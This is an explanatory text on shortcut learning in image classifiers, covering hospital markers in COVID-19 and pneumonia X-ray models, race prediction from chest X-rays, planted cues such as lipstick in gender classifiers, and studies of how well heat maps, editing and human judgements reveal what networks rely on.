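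A result of 0.36 is worse than guessing, and means the network usually rated a child's scan as more likely to be COVID-19 than a real COVID-19 scan. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the COVID-19 scans came from too many places to share a common look, so the network learned to recognise the older collections and labelled everything unfamiliar as COVID-19.

A researcher can also do the reverse and keep only the lungs. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, compared three ways of preparing more than 79,500 scans from several sources. Keeping only the lungs gave the worst result, but the researchers considered it the most explainable. With this method, the network correctly identified an average of 87.4 per cent of the scans in each class.

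Cropping to the lungs removes shoulders and lettering, but not differences in sharpness or contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check for these differences using "detectives", classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 scans from the others, the classes differ in the property it detects. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

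### Pneumonia scores that depended on the hospital

Recognising which hospital an X-ray came from helps a classifier whenever the disease is more common at one hospital than another. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

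They trained a network on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. On new scans from both, its AUC was 0.931. But within Mount Sinai alone it was 0.805, and within the NIH alone 0.733. The combined figure is higher because many of its pairs match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and the network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. About 92 per cent of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20 per cent of the others did. By the formula for a single yes-or-no cue, the hospital's name alone should therefore give

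AUC = ½ + ½ (0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a rule that ignored the picture and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate.

On the Indiana scans, the network's AUC was 0.815, no worse than its results within each of the two original hospitals. The score was low because the network could no longer use the difference in pneumonia rates between those two hospitals, not because it coped badly with a new one.

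To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5 per cent of the patients in every set, and only its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
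| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers varied the link between hospital and disease and measured the effect. The network did better at the two original hospitals as their disease rates became more unequal. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals extend about 0.09 to either side of each figure.

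A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95 per cent of the NIH scans and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans. Its maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have been enough to hide which hospital a scan came from. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH scans into 49 regions each, and on average 36 of the 49 were enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. This probably overstates how local the cues are, because each region's value in the last layer also depends on pixels well outside that region.

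Using scans from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its ward scans in all 6,254 cases. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency scans with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

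### Swapping the markers on COVID-19 scans

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested a network on scans from new hospitals and searched for the cues it used. They trained it on 408 COVID-19 scans from the same online repository and 112,120 NIH scans. On scans from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it lost half its predictive performance. They expected a network trained on the Spanish scans to do better, since both classes came from one region. But it too did well on new scans from its own source and poorly on the others, in this case the American and online ones.

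A fall like this can have causes other than shortcuts. The Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory tests, so some "positive" scans might show no visible disease. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test counting only scans in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. Simpler networks had the same gap.

In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of scans from one institution and found AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67. Performance can evidently change a good deal even within one hospital, which is another reason for caution.

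DeGrave and colleagues then traced the cues in several steps:

1. **Importance maps.** They blended each scan gradually from reference scans and measured how sensitive the score was to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the corners and the diaphragm.
2. **Generated counterparts.** They trained generative networks to turn a negative scan into one that would pass for positive, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.
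3. **Composites.** They averaged the scans in each of the four collections. The markers and borders visibly differed from one average to the next.
4. **Swaps.** They exchanged the markers between a positive and a negative scan and ran the classifier again.

The swaps are the most convincing step. In the published example, the new marker lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive scan (dividing the odds by about 280) and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one (multiplying the odds by about a million). The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. This comparison controls for the disturbance that any pasted patch causes, which masking with a plain black square does not do. Moving the shoulders of a negative scan to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive scans, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

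The composites also worked better here than they did for faces, because nobody could mistake a left-right marker for a symptom.

Testing at a new hospital can't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, as well as whether the X-ray beam had passed front to back or back to front. If men tested positive more often at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier that detected sex would keep some of its accuracy without using information from the lungs.

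### Predicting race from an X-ray

Unlike the COVID-19 classifiers, networks that predict race keep nearly all of their accuracy at new hospitals. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained them on three collections of chest X-rays. They used the race that patients had reported, which they define as a social category and not as genetic ancestry. These are the AUCs for separating Black patients from the others:

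| Trained on | New scans from the same collection | The other two collections |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 and 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.980 | 0.955 and 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.992 | 0.970 and 0.973 |

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from such scans. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tested whether body measurements or disease could account for the result:

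| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Scans with no recorded disease | 0.95 |
| Scans with the brightest pixels dimmed, to hide bone density | 0.95 to 0.96 |

A low AUC for body mass index does not rule out body shape as a cue, because body mass index is a poor measure of shoulder width or fat distribution. Testing the network within groups of similar body mass index is a stricter check, and the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 in those groups. The dimming test is weaker than it may look, because capping the brightness flattens the inside of a bone but can leave its outline. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

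After training on a set in which the races had equal rates of disease, the network's AUC was only 0.75, which does not fit the other results. Disease may matter more than the labels suggest, since fourteen yes-or-no labels leave out severity. Or balancing the set may have left too few scans to train the network well. Training on a random set of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

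### Masks and filters that left the signal in place

*Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint of the same study by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, reports a masking test done without retraining the model. The researchers covered the area that a heat map had marked as most important, and the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.79. The published article gives the lowest result for any group as 0.67. At either level, the network could still predict race. The large black rectangle may also have caused part of the fall, because the network was convolutional and had been trained on complete scans.

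The same caution applies to the lung test. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.74 with only the lungs visible and 0.85 with only the rest of the scan visible. The lungs may contain less information about race, or the network may have been less accurate because the lungs were shown on an empty background.

Their retrained test avoids that difficulty. They divided the scans into nine equal patches, removed one from every scan, and trained a new network. Whichever patch was missing, the AUC for separating white patients from the others was 0.90 or 0.91. They also trained networks on one enlarged patch at a time:

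| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A little arithmetic shows why removing a single patch changes so little. Suppose that each patch separates the groups by dᵢ standard deviations, that scores follow bell curves, and that the patches provide independent evidence. The best combination of all nine then separates the groups by

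d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₉²).

With nine equally useful patches, removing one reduces d by only 6 per cent, which would lower an AUC of 0.91 to 0.90. The drop is small for a different reason than in the brightness example for the dating photographs, where the classifier stayed fixed.

The actual patches were not independent. If they had been, and all nine together gave an AUC of 0.91, one patch alone would give only about 0.67. Eight of the nine did much better than that, so they must contain largely the same information. Any remaining patch can therefore replace a missing one, like the second eye in the earlier example. The repetition could come from exposure or image processing, which affect the whole scan, or from a property of the body that shows in many places.

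#### Filtering by spatial frequency

Since no region held the signal, the researchers divided the scans by fineness of detail. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves describe large areas of light and dark, and narrow waves describe edges and texture. The number of times a wave repeats across the picture is its spatial frequency. A low-pass filter keeps only the broad waves, which blurs the picture, and a high-pass filter keeps only the narrow ones.

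Networks trained on high-pass pictures could still predict race when the radiologists could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Networks trained on blurred pictures did well until the blur was severe. Banerjee and colleagues also kept or removed one band of frequencies at a time, again measuring the AUC for white patients:

| Band of frequencies | Only this band | Everything except this band |
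|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

As with the patches, almost any band is enough, and none is necessary. The cue may still be related to anatomy. A sharp edge, such as the border of a rib, contains waves of every frequency, so a network can recover its position from many different bands. People can't see the rib in a high-pass picture because little contrast is left, but low contrast affects a network much less.

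Shrinking the scans weakened the signal. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 at 160 by 160 pixels, but fell to 0.72 at 16 by 16 and 0.63 at 4 by 4. The 16 grey values in a 4 by 4 image predict race slightly better than chance, but most of the accuracy depends on finer detail.

### Scanner settings as part of the explanation

Gichoya and colleagues argue that local habits in taking scans can't explain their result, because it held across hospitals and also for networks trained on scans from a single machine. These tests make a cue like the Mount Sinai tokens very unlikely, but they don't exclude settings that vary from patient to patient in the same way everywhere. Technicians adjust the exposure and framing to each patient's body, and very ill patients have their scans in bed. If such choices correlate with race across American hospitals, a classifier can use them in all three collections.

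Lotter tested this kind of explanation in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*. He reported that acquisition parameters, the settings used to take a scan, influence the recognition of race. He also reported that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which disease classifiers wrongly call patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. *Drop the shortcuts*, also from 2024, reported that image augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random, made race harder to detect and improved fairness. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites both articles.

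Both findings suggest that part of the signal comes from how a scan is made or presented. But a setting can influence a network's race score without accounting for most of its accuracy. To measure how much of the accuracy depends on these settings, a researcher would have to equalise them across patients, retrain the network, and see how far the AUC falls from 0.98.

Ultrasound gave a different result from X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at a second institution, but they predicted race much less well, and that result did not carry over reliably. The researchers attribute the limited success with race to known confounders that differ between racial groups. The strong signal for race in X-rays may depend on how X-rays pass through the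 body or how software processes the images, or a view of the heart may leave out the relevant anatomy.

*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without an image. Vital signs don't show bones or body outline, so the possible causes include differences in health, treatment or measuring instruments.

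It is also unclear how often disease classifiers use the signal. Banerjee and colleagues kept a disease-detection network unchanged and trained only a new final step to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The network's embedding therefore contained information about race, but its disease scores might not depend on that information. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, which goes further than this evidence allows.

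No one has yet identified the physical features behind most of the accuracy, or measured how much of it comes from patients' bodies and how much from the way the scan was made. Researchers can't X-ray the same patients repeatedly at different settings, because each scan exposes them to more radiation. But they could process the detector's raw reading from one exposure in several ways and compare the race scores. Any change in the score would have to come from the processing, because the patient and the exposure would be the same.

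## Gender classifiers and other models whose cue is known in advance

Nobody knows which features classifiers use to predict race from X-rays, so nobody can tell whether the tests found the right ones. To measure how often a test succeeds, researchers can plant a cue in the training pictures, train a classifier on them, and check whether the test identifies the cue. They often use gender classifiers for this because lipstick, earrings and long hair correlate with the label and are easy to see.

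### Lipstick on a map of 19 regions

*FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) combines the importance maps of many faces into one. Maps of single faces can be inconsistent. For example, when a gender classifier had learned to rely on lipstick, the mouth did not stand out reliably in its maps of six random faces.

FaceX masks nothing. It starts from Grad-CAM, the method behind the heat maps of the Danish candidates, which gives every pixel a value G from 0 to 1. Other software divides the picture into 19 regions, including hair, skin, lips, background and accessories such as eyeglasses. For photograph i and region r, FaceX calculates

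IoR(i, r) = Σ G(i, p) / (number of pixels in r), summed over the pixels p in r.

It then averages this value over all the photographs that contain the region. An earring of 200 pixels with a total of 120 gets 0.6, while 10,000 pixels of skin with a total of 1,000 get 0.1. Dividing by the area keeps large regions from ranking high just because of their size. But the average leaves out photographs without earrings, so earrings can rank first even if hardly anyone wears them. The ranking measures how strongly the network responds to earrings where they appear, not how much they matter across the collection.

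FaceX also cuts each photograph into small squares to show what the network responds to within a region. It adds up the Grad-CAM values in the part of each square that lies inside the region, and displays the squares with the highest totals. For classifiers with smiling as the planted cue, the top 20 squares clearly showed smiles. A square showing lips with lipstick is harder to interpret because it also shows the lips' shape and expression, so the viewer has to infer that the lipstick is what matters.

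Sarridis and colleagues planted their cues in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 labelled photographs of faces. For lipstick, they chose training photographs in which 99 per cent of the women wore it and 99 per cent of the men did not. Lipstick alone would then give an AUC of 0.99. They tested the classifier on faces in which lipstick and gender were unrelated, and noted where the lips came in the ranking. They did the same with other cues, and with age in place of gender:

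| Planted cue | Rank of its region, gender classifier | Rank of its region, age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Smile | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The average rank is 2.25, compared with 10 for a region picked at random from 19. For gender and eyeglasses, the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked highest. Sarridis and colleagues suggest this happened because the classifier had seen too few people with glasses. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, so they may have placed some of the response to the frames on the face around them.

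The lipstick result is less impressive than it looks, because the lips also ranked first for a gender classifier trained on CelebA without a planted cue. Lipstick and gender are already correlated in CelebA, so that classifier may have learned the same shortcut, but it may also use the shape of the lips. When the researchers trained on FairFace, a collection balanced for gender and race, the lips fell to 13th place. That supports the lipstick explanation, although the two collections differ in other ways.

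Sarridis and colleagues concede that a classifier doesn't have to learn the cue they planted, which makes their experiments with two planted cues hard to judge. The region of one cue had an average rank of 1.25, but the other averaged 6.67, and both were in the top three in only 4 of 12 experiments. The researchers argue that a network learns the easier cue and neglects the other, but FaceX could also have missed a cue the network was using. The rankings are consistent with both explanations.

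### Gender cues outside the face

FaceX can only rank the regions on its list. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for cues in whole scenes, using two large collections of everyday photographs, COCO and OpenImages. The gender labels came from captions or from annotators' impressions. The researchers removed different parts of the pictures and trained a new classifier for every version, so all of these are retrained tests:

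| What the pictures still showed | Classifier trained on that version | AUC, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | image network | 0.934 |
| The person on a black background | image network | 0.927 |
| The person's outline, filled with white, on black | image network | 0.748 |
| A white box in the person's place, on black | image network | 0.580 |
| The scene, with the person's outline blacked out | image network | 0.796 |
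| The scene, with a black box over the person | image network | 0.708 |
| 7 by 7 pixels in colour | image network | 0.592 |
| The average red, green and blue | logistic regression | 0.580 |
| A list of the objects present | logistic regression | 0.754 |

The scene around the person clearly contains information about gender, but part of the 0.796 AUC comes from the shape of the masked area. Covering the person with a box instead of an exact outline lowers the AUC to 0.708. The size of the box is still a clue, because women fill 18 per cent of the picture on average and men 13 per cent.

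Meister and colleagues suggest that average colour predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are close to the camera and have lighter skin. Skateboards and ties were among the best predictors of "male", and handbags and hair driers were among the best predictors of "female". Some of these links hold in more than one image collection, since the network trained on COCO scenes with a box over the person reached 0.607 on OpenImages without further training.

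These figures don't show whether a classifier trained on complete photographs uses the scene. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, without modifying them. They asked neutral questions, such as whether the person shown could become a teacher. Their bias score is the share of pictures of men that got a "yes" minus the share of pictures of women that did. They then altered the scenes but not the people. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20.1 per cent. Slightly blurring the backgrounds of COCO pictures changed its score by 166 per cent. Changing the lighting, which barely predicts gender in most of these collections, had little effect.

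The models therefore respond to the surroundings, but the percentages make the effect look larger than it is. A rise in the score from 0.010 to 0.026 is an increase of 160 per cent, although the answers have changed for fewer than 2 pictures in 100. Missingness bias from the black patches can also change the score if it is stronger in pictures of one gender.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

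Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital's tag can collect X-rays with the tag and see whether an importance map marks the tag. Discovering the problem without suspecting the tag is much harder. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested both tasks.

They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In each collection, they added a cue to the training pictures of only one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

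Unlike Sarridis and colleagues, the researchers checked whether each classifier had learned its cue. They took new pictures that the classifier had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the fraction that it then assigned to the cue's class, called the "spurious score". If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older patients' hands makes the classifier label 180 of them "before puberty", the score is 180/200, or 0.9. They treated a classifier as reliant on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

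They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Gradient maps**, in four versions, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel.
- **TCAV**, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines in advance.
- **Influence functions**, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction.

The experiments did not include occlusion maps, so they say nothing directly about masking.

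When the researchers knew the cue and could see it in the picture, the gradient maps usually marked it. But the maps also marked the tag when the classifier ignored it. The table shows how closely the simplest gradient maps resembled an ideal map with only the tag marked, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Classifier | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
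| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

For dogs, the maps made the classifier that ignored the tag look more reliant on it than the classifier that used it. One likely reason is that lettering has hard edges, and a network's filters respond to edges even if its answer doesn't depend on them. A map that marks the tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it, unless a similar map from a normal classifier leaves the tag unmarked.

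TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur, which the gradient maps also failed to show reliably. No map can mark a cue if the researcher looks only at pictures that don't contain it.

#### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The answers ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". The researchers told some participants that the classifier might rely on an unwanted cue. These are the median answers for classifiers that did:

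| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the classifier. The other explanations made people less confident than those who saw none, but they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw the influential pictures without a warning also gave the normal classifier a 3, so they did not distinguish the bad classifier from the good one.

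These results support using explanations to confirm a visible cue, with a normal classifier for comparison, much more than using them to discover one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some types of explanation may be effective when the cue is unknown, and offers a way to compare all types in that setting.

### Shortcuts that affect only some pictures

In August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues published a method for cues that appear in different places in different pictures (*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*). They trained one classifier to recognise blond hair, using CelebA photographs in which 90 per cent of the blond people were women and 90 per cent of the others were men. They then compared its importance maps with those of a reference network, trained for the same task on a roughly balanced set of photographs, and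 a gender network, trained to tell men from women.

For each photograph, they divided the three maps into cells and ranked the cells by importance. They used linear regression to remove whatever the reference map could predict from the other two maps, and correlated what was left:

ρ = corr(hair map without reference, gender map without reference).

A high ρ means the hair classifier and the gender network emphasise the same places for reasons the hair task doesn't explain. To find those places, the researchers rescaled both remainders to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplied them cell by cell. Cells with a large positive product are the "shortcut" cells. A similar comparison with the reference network gives the "task" cells. In the face images, the task cells were mostly in the hair and the shortcut cells mostly lower down, around the clothing and background.

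Finally, the researchers grouped photographs with similar patterns. The ten faces most typical of one group were mostly blond men, and the classifier got nine of the ten wrong. An average map of the whole collection could have hidden this pattern. But the researchers already had labels for gender and hair colour, so a simple table of errors would also have shown that the classifier did badly on blond men.

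#### Masking the shortcut cells

To test the maps, Achara and colleagues left the trained classifiers unchanged and masked 32 of the 256 cells in each picture, or 12.5 per cent. They measured the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst of four subgroups, such as blond women and blond men. These are the results for faces and for chest X-rays, in which the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the planted cue was the patient's sex:

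| Pictures and network | No mask | Shortcut cells | Task cells | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, convolutional | 27.6 | 28.8 | 69.8 | 38.5 |
| Faces, transformer | 23.7 | 28.1 | 74.4 | 32.5 |
| X-rays, convolutional | 41.4 | 35.5 | 46.8 | 35.7 |
| X-rays, transformer | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |

If the classifier gets its shortcut from the shortcut cells, masking them should narrow the gap. Masking them widened the gap slightly on faces and narrowed it on X-rays, but for the X-ray convolutional network, masking random cells had almost the same effect. Only the X-ray transformer clearly showed the expected effect. Masking the shortcut cells narrowed the gap in 3 of the 10 combinations of image collection and network type.

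Masking the task cells usually did much more damage, so the method seems better at finding evidence for the task than at finding the shortcut. Multiplying the two maps may be part of the reason. A cell with a remainder of −1.5 in both maps gets a product of +2.25, even though both networks gave it less importance than the reference map predicted. Achara and colleagues point this out and warn against treating the maps as proof of what causes a prediction.

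They also write that the masking tests "are not conclusive", both because of missingness bias and because masking doesn't show where the information about the shortcut travels inside the network. When they used smaller cells, random masks sometimes did more damage than the chosen ones.

The method can locate only a shortcut that someone already suspects. To train the gender network, the researchers had to suspect gender first and have labels for it.

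### Adding and removing lipstick

Editing a picture can test a suspected cue more directly than hiding a region. Suppose a gender classifier gives a photograph of a woman wearing lipstick a score of 0.95 for "woman". With a grey square over her mouth, the score drops to 0.60. The square has hidden the lipstick, the shape of her lips and her smile, and it has added a square. If the researcher instead changes only the colour of her lips to a natural shade, and the score drops to 0.93, lipstick accounts for little of the fall. For an edit that changes one attribute,

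effect = s(x with the attribute) − s(x without it).

Adebayo and colleagues compute their spurious score from an edit of this kind, but it counts only changed predictions. If lipstick raises every man's score for "woman" from 0.20 to 0.45, all the scores stay below 0.5, so no prediction changes and the spurious score is 0. Averaging the changes in the "woman" score would capture this large effect.

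It helps to test both adding and removing makeup, because a score already near 1 has little room to rise. Adding lipstick to men's faces may reveal an effect that adding more to women's faces would not. It also helps to remove lipstick and eyeshadow together, in case either alone is enough for a high score, as with the two eyes in the masking example.

Editing works best when the researcher controls every pixel, as with a hospital tag or the markers that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. A generative model can make more realistic edits but may change more than the researcher asked for. If it learned from photographs in which lipstick goes with long eyelashes and smooth skin, it may add those along with the lipstick, and the researcher will attribute their effect to the lipstick. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative edits because such models can introduce their own biases.

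A researcher can check an edited picture by subtracting it from the original to see which pixels changed. Running the photograph through the editor without asking for a change shows whether the editor's own traces affect the classifier's score. An edit of similar size unrelated to gender, such as recolouring the collar, gives a baseline.

#### An agent that looks for cues

Editing pictures still requires someone to think of a cue to test, such as lipstick. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model to do this. It proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and reads the classifier's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the cue. If the scores don't differ enough, it revises the conclusion and starts again.

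Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial models with built-in cues, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from earlier automated methods did, and improved as the agent revised them. The agent also reported cues in existing models. For example, one detector gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk. Nobody built that cue in, so the evidence for it is the difference in scores between generated pictures, and those pictures may differ in more than the crosswalk.

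Ten further models had two cues each. The agent found both cues in four of the five models that needed them together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped searching after finding one. The experiment is small, but it is another example of how tests can miss redundant cues.

The agent did worse on unusual cues, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men, probably because the language model was biased toward more familiar ones. The benchmark may also make discovery look easier than it is. Li and colleagues built most of the cues from short written descriptions, so those cues have names that a language model could come up with. A language model is much less likely to suggest a slight blur or a trace of file compression, and an image generator may not be able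 to add either on request.

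## Reading a single unit from the images that activate it most

A researcher with access to a network's internal values can rank pictures by any of them, not only by the final score. A common choice is the response of a single unit. In a convolutional network, a unit usually means one feature map, and its response to a picture is the average of the values in that map. If the pictures with the highest responses all show dogs' snouts, the researcher calls the unit a snout detector.

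### A ranking without a label

The viewer ranks the photographs as for composites, but by the unit's response instead of the class score, and looks at the top few side by side. Averaging them would usually give a blur, because the feature that activates the unit, such as a snout, can appear anywhere in the frame.

The main difference from ranking images by a class score is that a unit has no assigned meaning. Researchers can check a class name, such as "beagle", against labelled photographs, but "snout detector" is the viewer's guess, and there are no labels to check it against. A high response also doesn't count towards any one class, because later layers can give the same unit a positive weight for some classes and a negative weight for others.

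Researchers can also synthesize an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's response, with extra rules that keep the result from looking like static. Supporters argue that these synthetic images isolate what drives the unit, whereas photographs of snouts also show fur, collars and lawns. Composites have the same problem of correlated cues.

### Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

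If the pictures that activate a unit most explain it, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an older network trained on ImageNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

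In the first experiment, ten people judged 45 units. They were right 92 per cent of the time with natural photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without any examples, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other units, varied the number of examples:

| Examples shown | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating picture | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures | 91% | 72% |

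The result for natural photographs replicated almost exactly, but the result for synthetic images fell by ten points, so the synthetic result depends more on the people or units tested. Experts did no better than laypeople. Newer synthetic images may narrow the gap with natural photographs. *VITAL* (2025) reports that participants in a 58-person study found its images easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

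The experiment shows that a unit's top photographs usually have something in common that people can recognise in another top photograph. But the two photographs in each question came from opposite extremes. In questions with nine examples, the strongly activating photograph ranked among the top 110 of 50,000, and the weakly activating one among the bottom 20. The 92 per cent result is therefore very little evidence about the photographs in between. It also doesn't show that a participant's label for the unit is correct. If a unit responds to grass and its top photographs all show dogs on lawns, a participant who thinks "dogs" will still pick the new dog on a lawn over a teapot.

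### Predicting what a mask will do

In a stricter test, people predict how hiding part of an image will affect a unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the response most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. In the grass example, someone who thought the unit detected dogs would now choose the wrong copy.

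People who saw no examples were right 60 per cent of the time, and those who saw examples were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time, whether the examples were natural or synthetic. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better, so carelessness among participants doesn't explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides the plainer area, which requires no information about the unit, was right 63 per cent of the time.

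The examples therefore improved people's scores by only 6 or 7 points over guessing from the photograph alone. The test may have been hard partly because the two squares had similar effects on the unit in some photographs, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more.

### Larger networks and a shortcut in the test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, with 767 units and more than 130,000 answers. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, which is small and old, even though larger networks might have room to give each concept its own unit. Accuracy with natural examples was about 80 per cent for all nine. It dropped sharply when the test used photographs that produced less extreme responses in the units.

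Part of that 80 per cent comes from ruling out the wrong answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the test for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a transformer, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They could still see the weakly activating examples, and if those all show corn, the new photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer.

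In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which puts the transformer ahead. Subtraction is only one way to make the correction, however. Suppose that people recognise the unit's cue in a share k of the questions, and fall back on elimination, with accuracy b, in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b).

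This gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for the transformer, which is a tie.

To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks. One group clicked where they expected the response to be in a new picture. Another group described what the examples had in common. The researchers studied six transformers and analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people. They also replaced single units with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Each entry is meant to stand for one concept.

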